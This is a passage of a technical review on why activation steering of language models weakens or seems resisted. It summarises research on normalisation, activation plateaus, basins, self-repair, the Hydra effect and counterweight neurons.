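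In one example, the question was whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. The unsteered model stated a true fact and answered correctly. The steered model wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. In a logic puzzle, another steered model was told that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, and wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel".

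In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. For example, a model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning in a random sample of 200 answers that steering had reversed. In 47 of them, about a quarter, the reasoning relied on a false premise that supported the wrong answer. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults, which became more common at higher steering strengths.

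These results don't contradict ESR. Cox and colleagues classified only answers that had flipped, so their sample excludes any in which the model recovered. The models are also in the size range where McKenzie and colleagues found very few restarts. The vector was still on when the model chose its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the working and influenced that choice directly, which would explain the limes.

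Still, the contrast is consistent with the account that the model reacts to its own text. Unlike the paragraph on body positions, "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" reads naturally between the question and the answer that follows, so little in the text would prompt an apology.

A test without steering supports the same conclusion. Cox and colleagues replaced a model's correct working with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. On questions about anachronisms, the five models then changed their answers in 52–78% of cases. They rarely did so when the working was deleted, so they could answer without it but usually followed it when it was wrong. On questions about acceptable behaviour, they changed their answers to match the altered working in only 10–38% of cases.

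Cox and colleagues also steered GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, and the vector changed its answers little more than random vectors did. They suspect that such a model works out more of its answer in its written reasoning. If so, the vector may never have had much control over the answer, and its weak effect wouldn't count as resistance.

### Mistakes that pass without comment

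Unsteered models also leave many of their own errors uncorrected. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters to solve maths problems step by step and state their confidence after each step. Another language model located the first error in each of 2,017 flawed solutions. The steering in the paper's title is done with text, without changing the models' activations.

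At the step with that error, average confidence was still between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% of errors for the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the confidence ratings distinguished wrong steps from correct ones only slightly better than chance.

Written doubt had a much larger effect. Theron cut flawed solutions off at the first error and set the confidence rating to either 10% or 95% before letting the model continue. Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer in 20.8% of continuations with the low rating and 10.6% with the high one. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did so in 24.5% with the low rating and 2.0% with the high one. An explicit sentence, "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the step number filled in, raised Llama's success rate even further,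 to 35.2%, compared with 13.4% with its original rating. This makes it more plausible that the apology itself explains part of the later quality in the matched-prefix experiment, although the task and the model are different.

The low rating also had an effect after correct steps, reducing Llama's share of correct answers from 81.8% to 68.8%. When Theron added an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the rating fell below 50%, Llama with the low rating backtracked in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step. A written cue can thus make a model restart almost regardless of whether there is anything to correct, so the words "Wait, that's not right" are poor evidence that the model has found an error.

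The same data suggest that Llama detected its errors to some extent. Under that prompt, but with the rating set to 95%, it backtracked in 49.1% of continuations after an error and in at most 4.5% after a correct step. The error considerably changed what Llama did next, even though it had hardly changed the confidence Llama stated. Theron raises the possibility that models register uncertainty internally without expressing it in the percentage, and suggests checking the probabilities they assign to their own tokens.

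## How do later layers weaken a perturbation within one forward pass?

Damping can shrink a steering vector's effect before the model has produced any text. It has several causes, which affect some vectors more than others. Layers seem to suppress perturbations in arbitrary directions more than those in meaningful directions, and some apparent suppression is a perturbation changing into something else.

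### What normalisation does to an injected vector

As an example, a steering vector of length 17 is added at a right angle to an activation of length 100. This ratio is realistic, since *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used vectors about 17% as long as the activations at layers 15 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B to try to correct the model's mistakes on medical questions. The right angle is a reasonable simplification because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

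By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is √(100² + 17²), or about 101.4. The activation has turned by about 10 degrees (arctan 0.17). The next block receives a normalised copy. If normalisation brings the length back to 100, everything in the copy shrinks by 1.4%, so an injection of this strength barely weakens, falling from 17 to 16.8.

Normalisation has a larger effect on strong vectors. Doubling the vector's length from 17 to 34 nearly doubles the injected part of the normalised copy that the next block reads, from 16.8 to 32.2. But a vector of length 100 contributes 71, and doubling its length to 200 raises that only to 89. A vector that points exactly along the activation changes only the activation's length, so normalisation removes its effect completely from what the next block reads.

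The stream also grows as layers add to it. If later layers triple its length to 300 with content unrelated to the injection, the 17 units are still there, but they now turn the stream by only about 3 degrees. The vector's influence has fallen by two-thirds even though no layer has written anything to cancel it. This dilution would happen to any vector that later layers ignored.

A small turn can still have a large effect. Three of Liu's steering conditions changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers without improving its accuracy.

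### Activation plateaus

Trained layers distinguish between perpendicular directions that normalisation treats more or less alike. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the activations of two prompts after the first layer. They then reran the first prompt, replacing its last activation with a mixture of the two and gradually shifting the mixture towards the second.

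One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. As the activation was moved from one prompt's to the other's, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. When the prompts ended in the similar phrases "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate, as if both activations lay on the same plateau.

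Steering that carries an activation just past the edge of its plateau may therefore do far more than slightly weaker steering.

Plateaus come from training. In models with random weights, Janiak and colleagues found an almost straight line between the two outputs, and the jump grew sharper as training went on. The architecture alone, including normalisation, therefore doesn't produce plateaus. The researchers reported similar results in several other model families, with Gemma as an exception. However, the most detailed later study of plateaus did find them in its main model, Gemma-2-9B, using a different method.

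### Why a crowded model would need error correction

Plateaus could exist because models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more features than that must represent some of them in slightly overlapping directions.

The overlaps cause false readings. Suppose the directions for "French" and "cooking" have an overlap of 0.05. When "French" is active at strength 1, a layer that detects "cooking" reads 0.05, even if the text has nothing to do with food. If 100 active features each contribute 0.05 with random signs, the false reading is typically around 0.5, which the layer could easily treat as a weak but real signal. If the layer used such readings in its computation, its errors would carry into the next layer and mix with new ones.

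A model can avoid this by suppressing small readings and keeping large ones. In theoretical work from 2024, Hänni and colleagues argued that a network computing in superposition needs some correction of this kind. The correction would also remove a steering push in a random direction, because the push spreads thinly over very many features and each reading stays small. A push along a single feature would get through, because it produces one large reading that looks the same as a real signal.

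### Testing which directions get through

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction, which they call feature-specific error correction. They applied the length-preserving rotation described earlier at layer 2 and measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. The rotated activation is

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Here a is the original activation, ‖a‖ is its length, θ is the rotation angle, and d is a unit vector perpendicular to a. They repeated this on 30 snippets of web text and took the median response at each angle.

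The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce. "Breaking" therefore means a substantial downstream change rather than the first visible one. The results held when the threshold was halved or doubled.

The main comparison is between a direction and a mixture of two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the plateau-breaking angles for two directions on their own. For a mixture with proportions cos φ and sin φ, the sine s of its plateau-breaking angle fits the equation

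(s · cos φ / s₁)^p + (s · sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

This describes a superellipse, a curve whose shape depends on the exponent p. When p = 2, the curve is an ordinary ellipse and a mixture needs no extra push. As p rises, the curve bulges towards a rectangle, which means that mixtures need a bigger push than either pure direction. If correction is feature-specific, p should be above 2, because at p = 2 the response could single out at most as many directions as the model has dimensions, and superposition requires more.

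The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column shows how much extra push an even mixture of two directions needs when both have the same threshold, calculated from the median exponent.

| Type of direction | Origin | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean difference between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
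| SAE latents | Decoder directions of the most active latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | Search for the largest downstream change | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random difference | Mean difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0% |
| Random | Random numbers | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0% |
| Principal components (PCA) | Axes of greatest variation in activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −1% |

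The random-difference row is the most useful control because its directions are averaged from real activations in the same way as the contrastive ones and lack only a shared concept. Their exponent stays near 2, so the higher exponent for contrastive directions is probably related to meaning.

The 33 contrastive directions covered natural and programming languages as well as concepts such as gender, wealth, honesty and refusal. Their exponent also stayed above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Aya families. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

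### How large the protection is

With equal thresholds, s₁ = s₂, and an even mixture has cos φ = sin φ = 1/√2. The equation then gives

s / s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2.4, close to the mean for contrastive directions, this is 2^0.083, or about 1.06. The sine of the angle therefore has to be about 6% larger for the mixture than for a pure direction. If a pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture does so at about 32. For a single vector made of two features, a slight increase in strength would make up the difference.

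The true effect may be larger, since contrastive vectors only approximate the features the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the same test on a small artificial network whose features they knew. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3–3.4, or 12–15% for an even mixture. When they tilted the directions until the cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, the exponents fell to 2.3–2.6, near the values for real models.

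Protection should also increase with the number of features in the mixture. If the same formula holds for n equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large a push as a single direction, which is about 47% more for 100 directions and p = 2.4. Nobody has measured this in a language model. In the artificial network, random directions, which overlap a little with every feature, needed a push about 40% longer than the true features. In Gemma-2-9B, the two features the researchers plotted had a larger effect than random directions for at least 63% of the inputs at every angle.

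This kind of correction therefore protects a model least against directions that match its real features, which good steering vectors are meant to match. It can explain why a noisy vector needs more strength than a clean one. It explains poorly why a vector that matches a feature well would fail, because later layers should weaken that vector less than almost any other.

The experiment measured how much the later stream changed, not whether behaviour changed as intended, so a direction can break the plateau and still be useless for steering. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report, from preliminary work, that searching for the highest exponents finds directions that don't otherwise behave like features. Plateaus may also have a different cause. Real activations might occupy a thin, curved region of the space, with later layers moving anything just outside it back in. In that case, the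 difference between contrastive and control directions would remain, but it would be weaker evidence about superposition.

### Correction can lead to a new place

A perturbed activation may settle somewhere other than its original position, even though the word "correction" suggests a return to it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for regions, which they call basins, where layers bring nearby activations closer together relative to their surroundings. They found that activations from unrelated text usually sit in different basins, separated by a zone of strong stretching.

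In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found that activations from refusals and from helpful answers mostly fell into separate basins along a refusal direction. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. These later tokens are weak evidence for correction by the layers, because the start of the refusal was already part of the model's input. But the first token's result fits well with the idea that the same compression that absorbs a small push can hold an activation in a new basin once a larger push has moved it there.

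Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether aiming for a basin improves steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added a vector that turns English activations towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each activation so that the steered activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On general web text, 77.9% of next tokens were in Chinese with this method, compared with 74.8% with the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, and on Wikipedia text it was only about one percentage point. It still suggests that some steering fails because the vector stops short of the basin or overshoots it. An operator who used one strength for all activations would see this failure as resistance.

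Their most direct evidence for correction comes from artificial activations, which they drew at random with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Real activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but many layers made the artificial ones shorter. To do this, a layer must add a vector that points against the activation it received, which is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions. After several layers, the artificial activations began to grow at close to the normal rate. However, these activations were entirely artificial, rather than real ones with a steering vector added, and a normal growth rate doesn't show that an activation has regained any particular meaning.

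### Measurements of recovery across layers

Two groups have followed an injected perturbation through a model layer by layer. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (later revised and retitled *Detecting the Disturbance*), one group, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), injected concept vectors such as "origami" and "betrayal" into Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the perturbation decayed roughly exponentially along the injected vector, as described earlier.

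Exponential decay would mean that each layer removes a similar fraction of the remaining perturbation. If that fraction were 10%, 35% of the perturbation would remain after ten layers and 4% after thirty. Hahami and colleagues plot the decay but don't state its rate, and they don't show the same curve for a random vector. Their result therefore supports damping in one 32-layer model, but it doesn't show how strong the damping is or whether it depends on the vector's meaning.

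The other measurement comes from diffusion language models, which start with an answer made up entirely of masked tokens and fill these in over many steps, with one forward pass per step. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, and found that the residual stream carries an estimate of the share of the answer already filled in. They steered this estimate by subtracting the average activation for the current stage and adding the average for another.

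Steering at layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA worked as intended. Shifting the estimate towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and shifting it towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Dream responded similarly at layer 25 of 28. In the early layers, steering had little more effect than random vectors of the same length.

To find out why, Rulli and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 of LLaDA and read the progress estimate at every later layer with probes, small networks trained to predict progress from a single activation. The steered readings drifted back towards the unsteered ones and were nearly indistinguishable from them by the final layers. But when the model was steered towards extreme values, such as a completely finished answer, a gap remained even in deep layers, mostly at early steps, when nearly all of the answer was still masked. At later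 steps, the gap disappeared within a few layers of the injection.

The probes were less accurate in deep layers, which could make a surviving difference look smaller than it was. But the weak effect on the model's predictions also suggests that later layers weakened the perturbation, and that evidence doesn't depend on the probes.

Recovery may be particularly easy in this case because the model can compute its progress from the masked tokens, so later layers can recompute the value and overwrite a false one. Rulli and colleagues describe the model as recomputing this estimate several times. They also found that attention and feed-forward blocks write the progress signal in nearly opposite directions, which they suggest may help to correct it. The input does less to determine how cheerful the output should be, so later layers may have no correct value to restore after steering with a cheerfulness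 vector.

### Why the injection layer matters

A perturbation injected at a late layer avoids most of the damping that an early one undergoes, but the model has few layers left to turn it into behaviour.

The progress signal shows a benefit from steering late, but other experiments favour earlier layers. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained a single steering vector to reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The vector recovered most of the gain at lower and middle layers but was less effective near the output, even though late injection shifted the average activation at the next layer by a larger proportion. The size of the immediate disturbance is therefore a poor predictor of its eventual effect.

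One reason is that early layers may hold a concept in a form that the output can't use directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B by applying the model's output matrix to the residual stream at each layer and checking whether it produced the right tokens. For all five families of concepts, it never did at layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A small trained network could detect some of the concepts much earlier, with over 90% accuracy by layer 5 for the family of sequences. A vector injected early therefore depends on later layers to convert it into a form the output can use.

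When Hahami and colleagues altered one sentence by injecting a vector, Llama-3.1-8B could identify the sentence if the injection was at an early layer but not at a late one. They partly attribute this to damping, writing that an injection at layer 20 is "washed out" before it can affect the output. Damping doesn't explain the result well, because an injection at layer 20 passes through fewer layers than one at layer 2, so it should lose less if each layer removes a fraction of the vector. Their other explanation, that the model has too few layers left to turn the signal into an answer, fits the result better.

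### Is the perturbation removed or transformed?

A perturbation can shrink along the injected direction while growing in other directions. Suppose steering adds 5 units along a direction v. Some layers later, the difference between the steered and unsteered activations might be 100 units long, with only 2 units along v. A researcher who measured only the component along v would report a 60% loss, even though the whole difference had grown twentyfold.

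Perturbations can grow as they pass through later layers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia, a family of small open models. Changes to an activation's direction alone grew from a size of 5.0 to 123.8 by the final layer, a factor of 24.8. Changes to its length alone grew by a factor of 7.8, partly because normalisation absorbs some of them. These are absolute sizes, so the perturbations could still have shrunk relative to the residual stream if the stream grew faster. But this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that later layers generally erase injected perturbations.

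Hahami and colleagues' experiments suggest that their injected vectors changed form. In one test, they injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. They then read off the favoured answer from the stream at the last token, layer by layer. This answer was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where chance was 20%. The injection's effects therefore became easier to read at the last token over roughly the same layers in which the component along the vector decayed. Attention had carried information away from the altered sentence, so a measurement at the injection site alone would miss it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that, in a model trained to detect injections, later layers also rotate injected vectors towards a shared direction, which changes their form without erasing them.

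The phrase "active attenuation" therefore fits only part of the evidence. The decay along v does mean that some layers write in the opposite direction, much as other components can compensate for an ablated one. But a layer that reads a signal, uses it and erases the original copy would produce the same decay, even though the signal had affected the model's behaviour. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could run the steered model for about ten layers, then remove whatever remains along v and keep the rest of the difference from the unsteered activations. If the behaviour still changed, the later layers would have transformed the vector. If it returned to normal, the effect would have depended on what was left of v, and the decay would be a real loss of influence.

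## Why does removing a component often change less than expected?

Later layers can also offset an ablation, an effect called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating the head should lower the logit by at least 0.5, and by more if later components depend on its output. Often the logit falls by less, perhaps 0.2, because the contributions of other components rise by a total of 0.3.

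Three studies documented self-repair between 2022 and 2024, and the first two described it as other components starting to compensate for the removed one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that some components were already counteracting the removed one, and that its removal only stops them from doing so. If this is right, components may counteract steering in the same way.

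### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the correct name, here "Mary", in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer), attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, write in the opposite direction, which makes the model less confident in the name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this lower confidence reduces the penalty in training when the model is wrong.

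To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next. When they ablated the name movers, several other heads that don't normally copy the name to the output began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers, which suggests that the heads exist to take over when the name movers fail.

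### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to a token's logit, excluding any influence through later layers.

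In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed much more to the model's preferred token after the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Several late feed-forward networks, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where the changes were strongest. The feed-forward networks accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was deeper, and for nearly all of it when layer 23 was ablated.

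Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by itself, which would reward a model for having substitutes, but they didn't test this.

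Two simple mechanisms could hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose a component contributes 5. In erasure, a later component cancels whatever the first contributes, adding −5 while the first is intact and 0 once it is ablated, so the total is always 0. In self-repair proper, the later component adds 0 while the first is intact and 5 once it is ablated, so the total is always 5. The ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only self-repair proper involves a backup.

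### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks to ordinary training text and ablated one attention head at a time. Their measure is

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

With the numbers from the start of this section, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The experiments covered models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

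Rushing and Nanda found two partial explanations, one of which is the final normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides the stream by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes normalisation amplify the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later layer has responded to the removal. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

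The other explanation is erasure neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x. Together they contribute 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x registers as self-repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer, the one with the largest response offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts, which may be one reason why self-repair looked irregular.

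Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. After finding that normalisation contributes to self-repair, they warned that much of it might be a side effect of putting a model into a state that no input would produce. They also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer refines the model's prediction of the next token and that several heads can do the same job. In this account, the earliest head does the job and signals that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, a later one can do the job instead.

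Some evidence from GPT-2 Small fits this idea. The backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text, without any ablation. In the original task, they also start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They therefore seem more like ordinary heads with overlapping functions than heads that serve only as backups. However, heads that perform basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

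### Every ablation as a dose

An ablation compares only two states, with the component and without it, so it can fail to distinguish a backup that switches on at a certain signal level from a component that responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps to tell them apart.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then set the core's activation to

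a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two partner statements, Δ is the partner's activation minus the current statement's, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the core has its normal value. At λ = 0, it carries no information about whether the statement is true. At λ = −1, it has the value from the opposite statement, so its signal is fully reversed.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to 4 would remove the signal. Setting it to 0, the usual way to ablate a neuron, gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past full reversal, and a dose of 2 on the false statement, which doubles the normal signal. Replacing the activation with one from a random prompt gives a random dose, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported.

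Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution of a later unit follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

*E* is how much the unit favours the correct answer, *own* is the part of *E* that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength and sign of the unit's response to the core's signal. A counterweight is a unit with negative γ, and a relay is a unit with positive γ. The numbers in the table are invented.

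| Core signal | λ | Counterweight (own = 1, γ = −3) | Idle counterweight (own = 3, γ = −3) | Relay (own = 1, γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Removed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversed | −1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

In the normal model, the first counterweight works against the correct answer, contributing −2. Deleting the core's signal raises the counterweight's contribution by 3, to 1. If the core had been contributing 5, the total would fall by only 2, and a researcher would measure 60% self-repair. But the counterweight's γ is the same before and after, so the deletion has stopped it from opposing the correct answer without activating any new mechanism.

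The idle counterweight is harder to classify. It contributes nothing in the normal model and 3 after deletion, as a backup would, yet it follows the same law. Whether it counts as a backup depends partly on how the term is defined. Gradually weakening the signal would distinguish it from a true switch, because its contribution should rise steadily, while a switch's would stay flat and then jump.

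### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They searched the weights for directions that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The core could influence 81 of these directions, and 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a γ reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

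One neuron in Gemma promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, it contributed −1.42 in the normal model and +0.47 with the core's signal reversed. The fitted line predicts a contribution of about −0.33 with the signal removed, so the neuron would still count against the correct answer, but only about a quarter as strongly as in the normal model.

To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in these contributions, with Mistral the lowest and Llama the highest. Slightly curved lines predicted the contributions much better, so the law is an approximation. However, allowing for the curve changed γ by only 0.6–2.5%.

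This is good evidence that the average response is gradual, but weaker evidence against switches, because each point averages hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly. The finding that many units oppose the correct answer before any intervention is more persuasive, since it doesn't depend on the shape of the line.

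The weights also help predict the size of γ. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. Closer alignment went with a larger response in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). The weights don't predict the sign of γ, however, so they can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. A backup would also have to read the core's output, directly or indirectly, to respond to its absence. The correlation shows that the responses reflect the trained network, but not which account is right.

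Normalisation explains little of these results. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the change for the strongest counterweights in three of the models, and it can't turn opposition into support because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is compatible with this because the interventions differed. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's usual output, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another value, which needn't shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their figure doesn't apply to deletion.

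The law holds only over a limited range. Past full reversal, the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their lines.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John, treating heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those were backup name movers. Two other backup name movers showed no measurable response. The strongest counterweight was the negative name mover 10.7, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit may therefore come from one head that suppresses the name less when the name movers stop contributing.

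### What remains open

Apart from this small circuit, the evidence comes from one true/false task, measured only at the token where the model answers. Nobody has shown that the law holds while a model writes several paragraphs. Ahmad and colleagues also selected directions with recognisable meanings, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

Counterweights vary a lot in importance, even within this task. With the core's signal reversed, Gemma still answered correctly on average, and interfering with its neuron for "wrong" removed 31% of the remaining preference for the correct answer on true statements. The same test on Llama's strongest counterweight removed 1.7%. Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat McGrath and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 70% restoration their law would explain. They also acknowledge that their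 results don't rule out units that respond only after an ablation.

Their counterweight account still seems the better starting point. It explains both erasure neurons and negative name movers with one rule, and it doesn't assume that training prepared models for an intervention that never happens in normal use. But it is well supported only for the units they measured. The growth of attention layer 20 in the Hydra experiment could be a counterweight, a backup or both.

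### From removing a signal to adding one

Activation steering usually adds a signal. If the dose law extends to this case, a counterweight would oppose the addition too. If steering doubles the core's signal, from λ = 1 to λ = 2, the contribution of the unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 falls from −2 to −5. If the extra signal alone would have moved the output by 5, the output now moves by only 2. Steering the other way, from λ = 1 to λ = 0, raises the unit's contribution by 3, which opposes the change by the same amount.

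A counterweight responds to a particular signal, so it should oppose a vector most strongly when the vector closely matches that signal. Counterweights could therefore explain why models damp vectors that match their real features. Activation plateaus explain this damping poorly. Relays would amplify the vector instead, so the net effect depends on which units respond to it.

Ahmad and colleagues provide some support for this extension. They trained a perturbation, which they describe as a steering vector, and applied it at every layer. Of the 31 directions they compared, 15 came to support the correct answer on both true and false statements with the core reversed, with the perturbation applied, and with both together. The reaction therefore occurs with more than one way of disturbing the model. But they didn't test doses above 1, where steering strengthens a signal that is already present.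 If the response levels off there, as it does past full reversal, strong steering would exceed the opposition.

Other parts of self-repair don't apply as easily to steering. Backup components compensate for a missing signal, so they have nothing to replace when steering adds too much of one. Normalisation still has an effect, but adding a large vector usually increases the norm of the residual stream rather than reducing it.

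Self-repair also makes it harder to interpret the earlier experiment in which McKenzie and colleagues ablated 26 latents in Llama-3.3-70B and about three-quarters of the restarts remained. Other components may have offset part of the ablation, which would mean the latents normally matter more than the result suggests, but the experiment didn't test for this.

Counterweights are a poor explanation for the restarts, which come partway through an answer. With a fixed γ and constant steering, a counterweight should oppose the steering about as strongly in the first sentence as in the tenth.

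## How can resistance be told apart from a steering vector that does not work?

Many steering vectors fail because they never controlled the behaviour, which explains the failure without damping or counterweights. Evidence of resistance must therefore show both that the vector changes the behaviour under some conditions and that something in the model then reduces that change.

### Uneven and reversed effects

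Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed how uneven steering can be in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They steered the models on each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour. A straight line fitted to the seven differences slopes upwards if the vector works as intended and downwards if it has the opposite effect.

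In several datasets, the line sloped downwards for almost half of the questions. The average effect over such a dataset can be close to zero even if the vector moves nearly every answer.

Part of the cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomly chosen whether A or B matched the behaviour so that the vectors wouldn't favour a letter, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and 1.5 in favour of B. The total is 2.5 when B matches the behaviour, but −0.5 when A does, in which case the steering seems to have backfired.

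A mechanism that resists steering could also reverse its effect by overcorrecting. But it would respond to the concept being steered, so swapping the labels A and B should make little difference. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions in some datasets, but most of the variation remained unexplained in others.

The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that the data used to make the vector is often the problem, although the same pattern would appear if both models resisted the same concepts.

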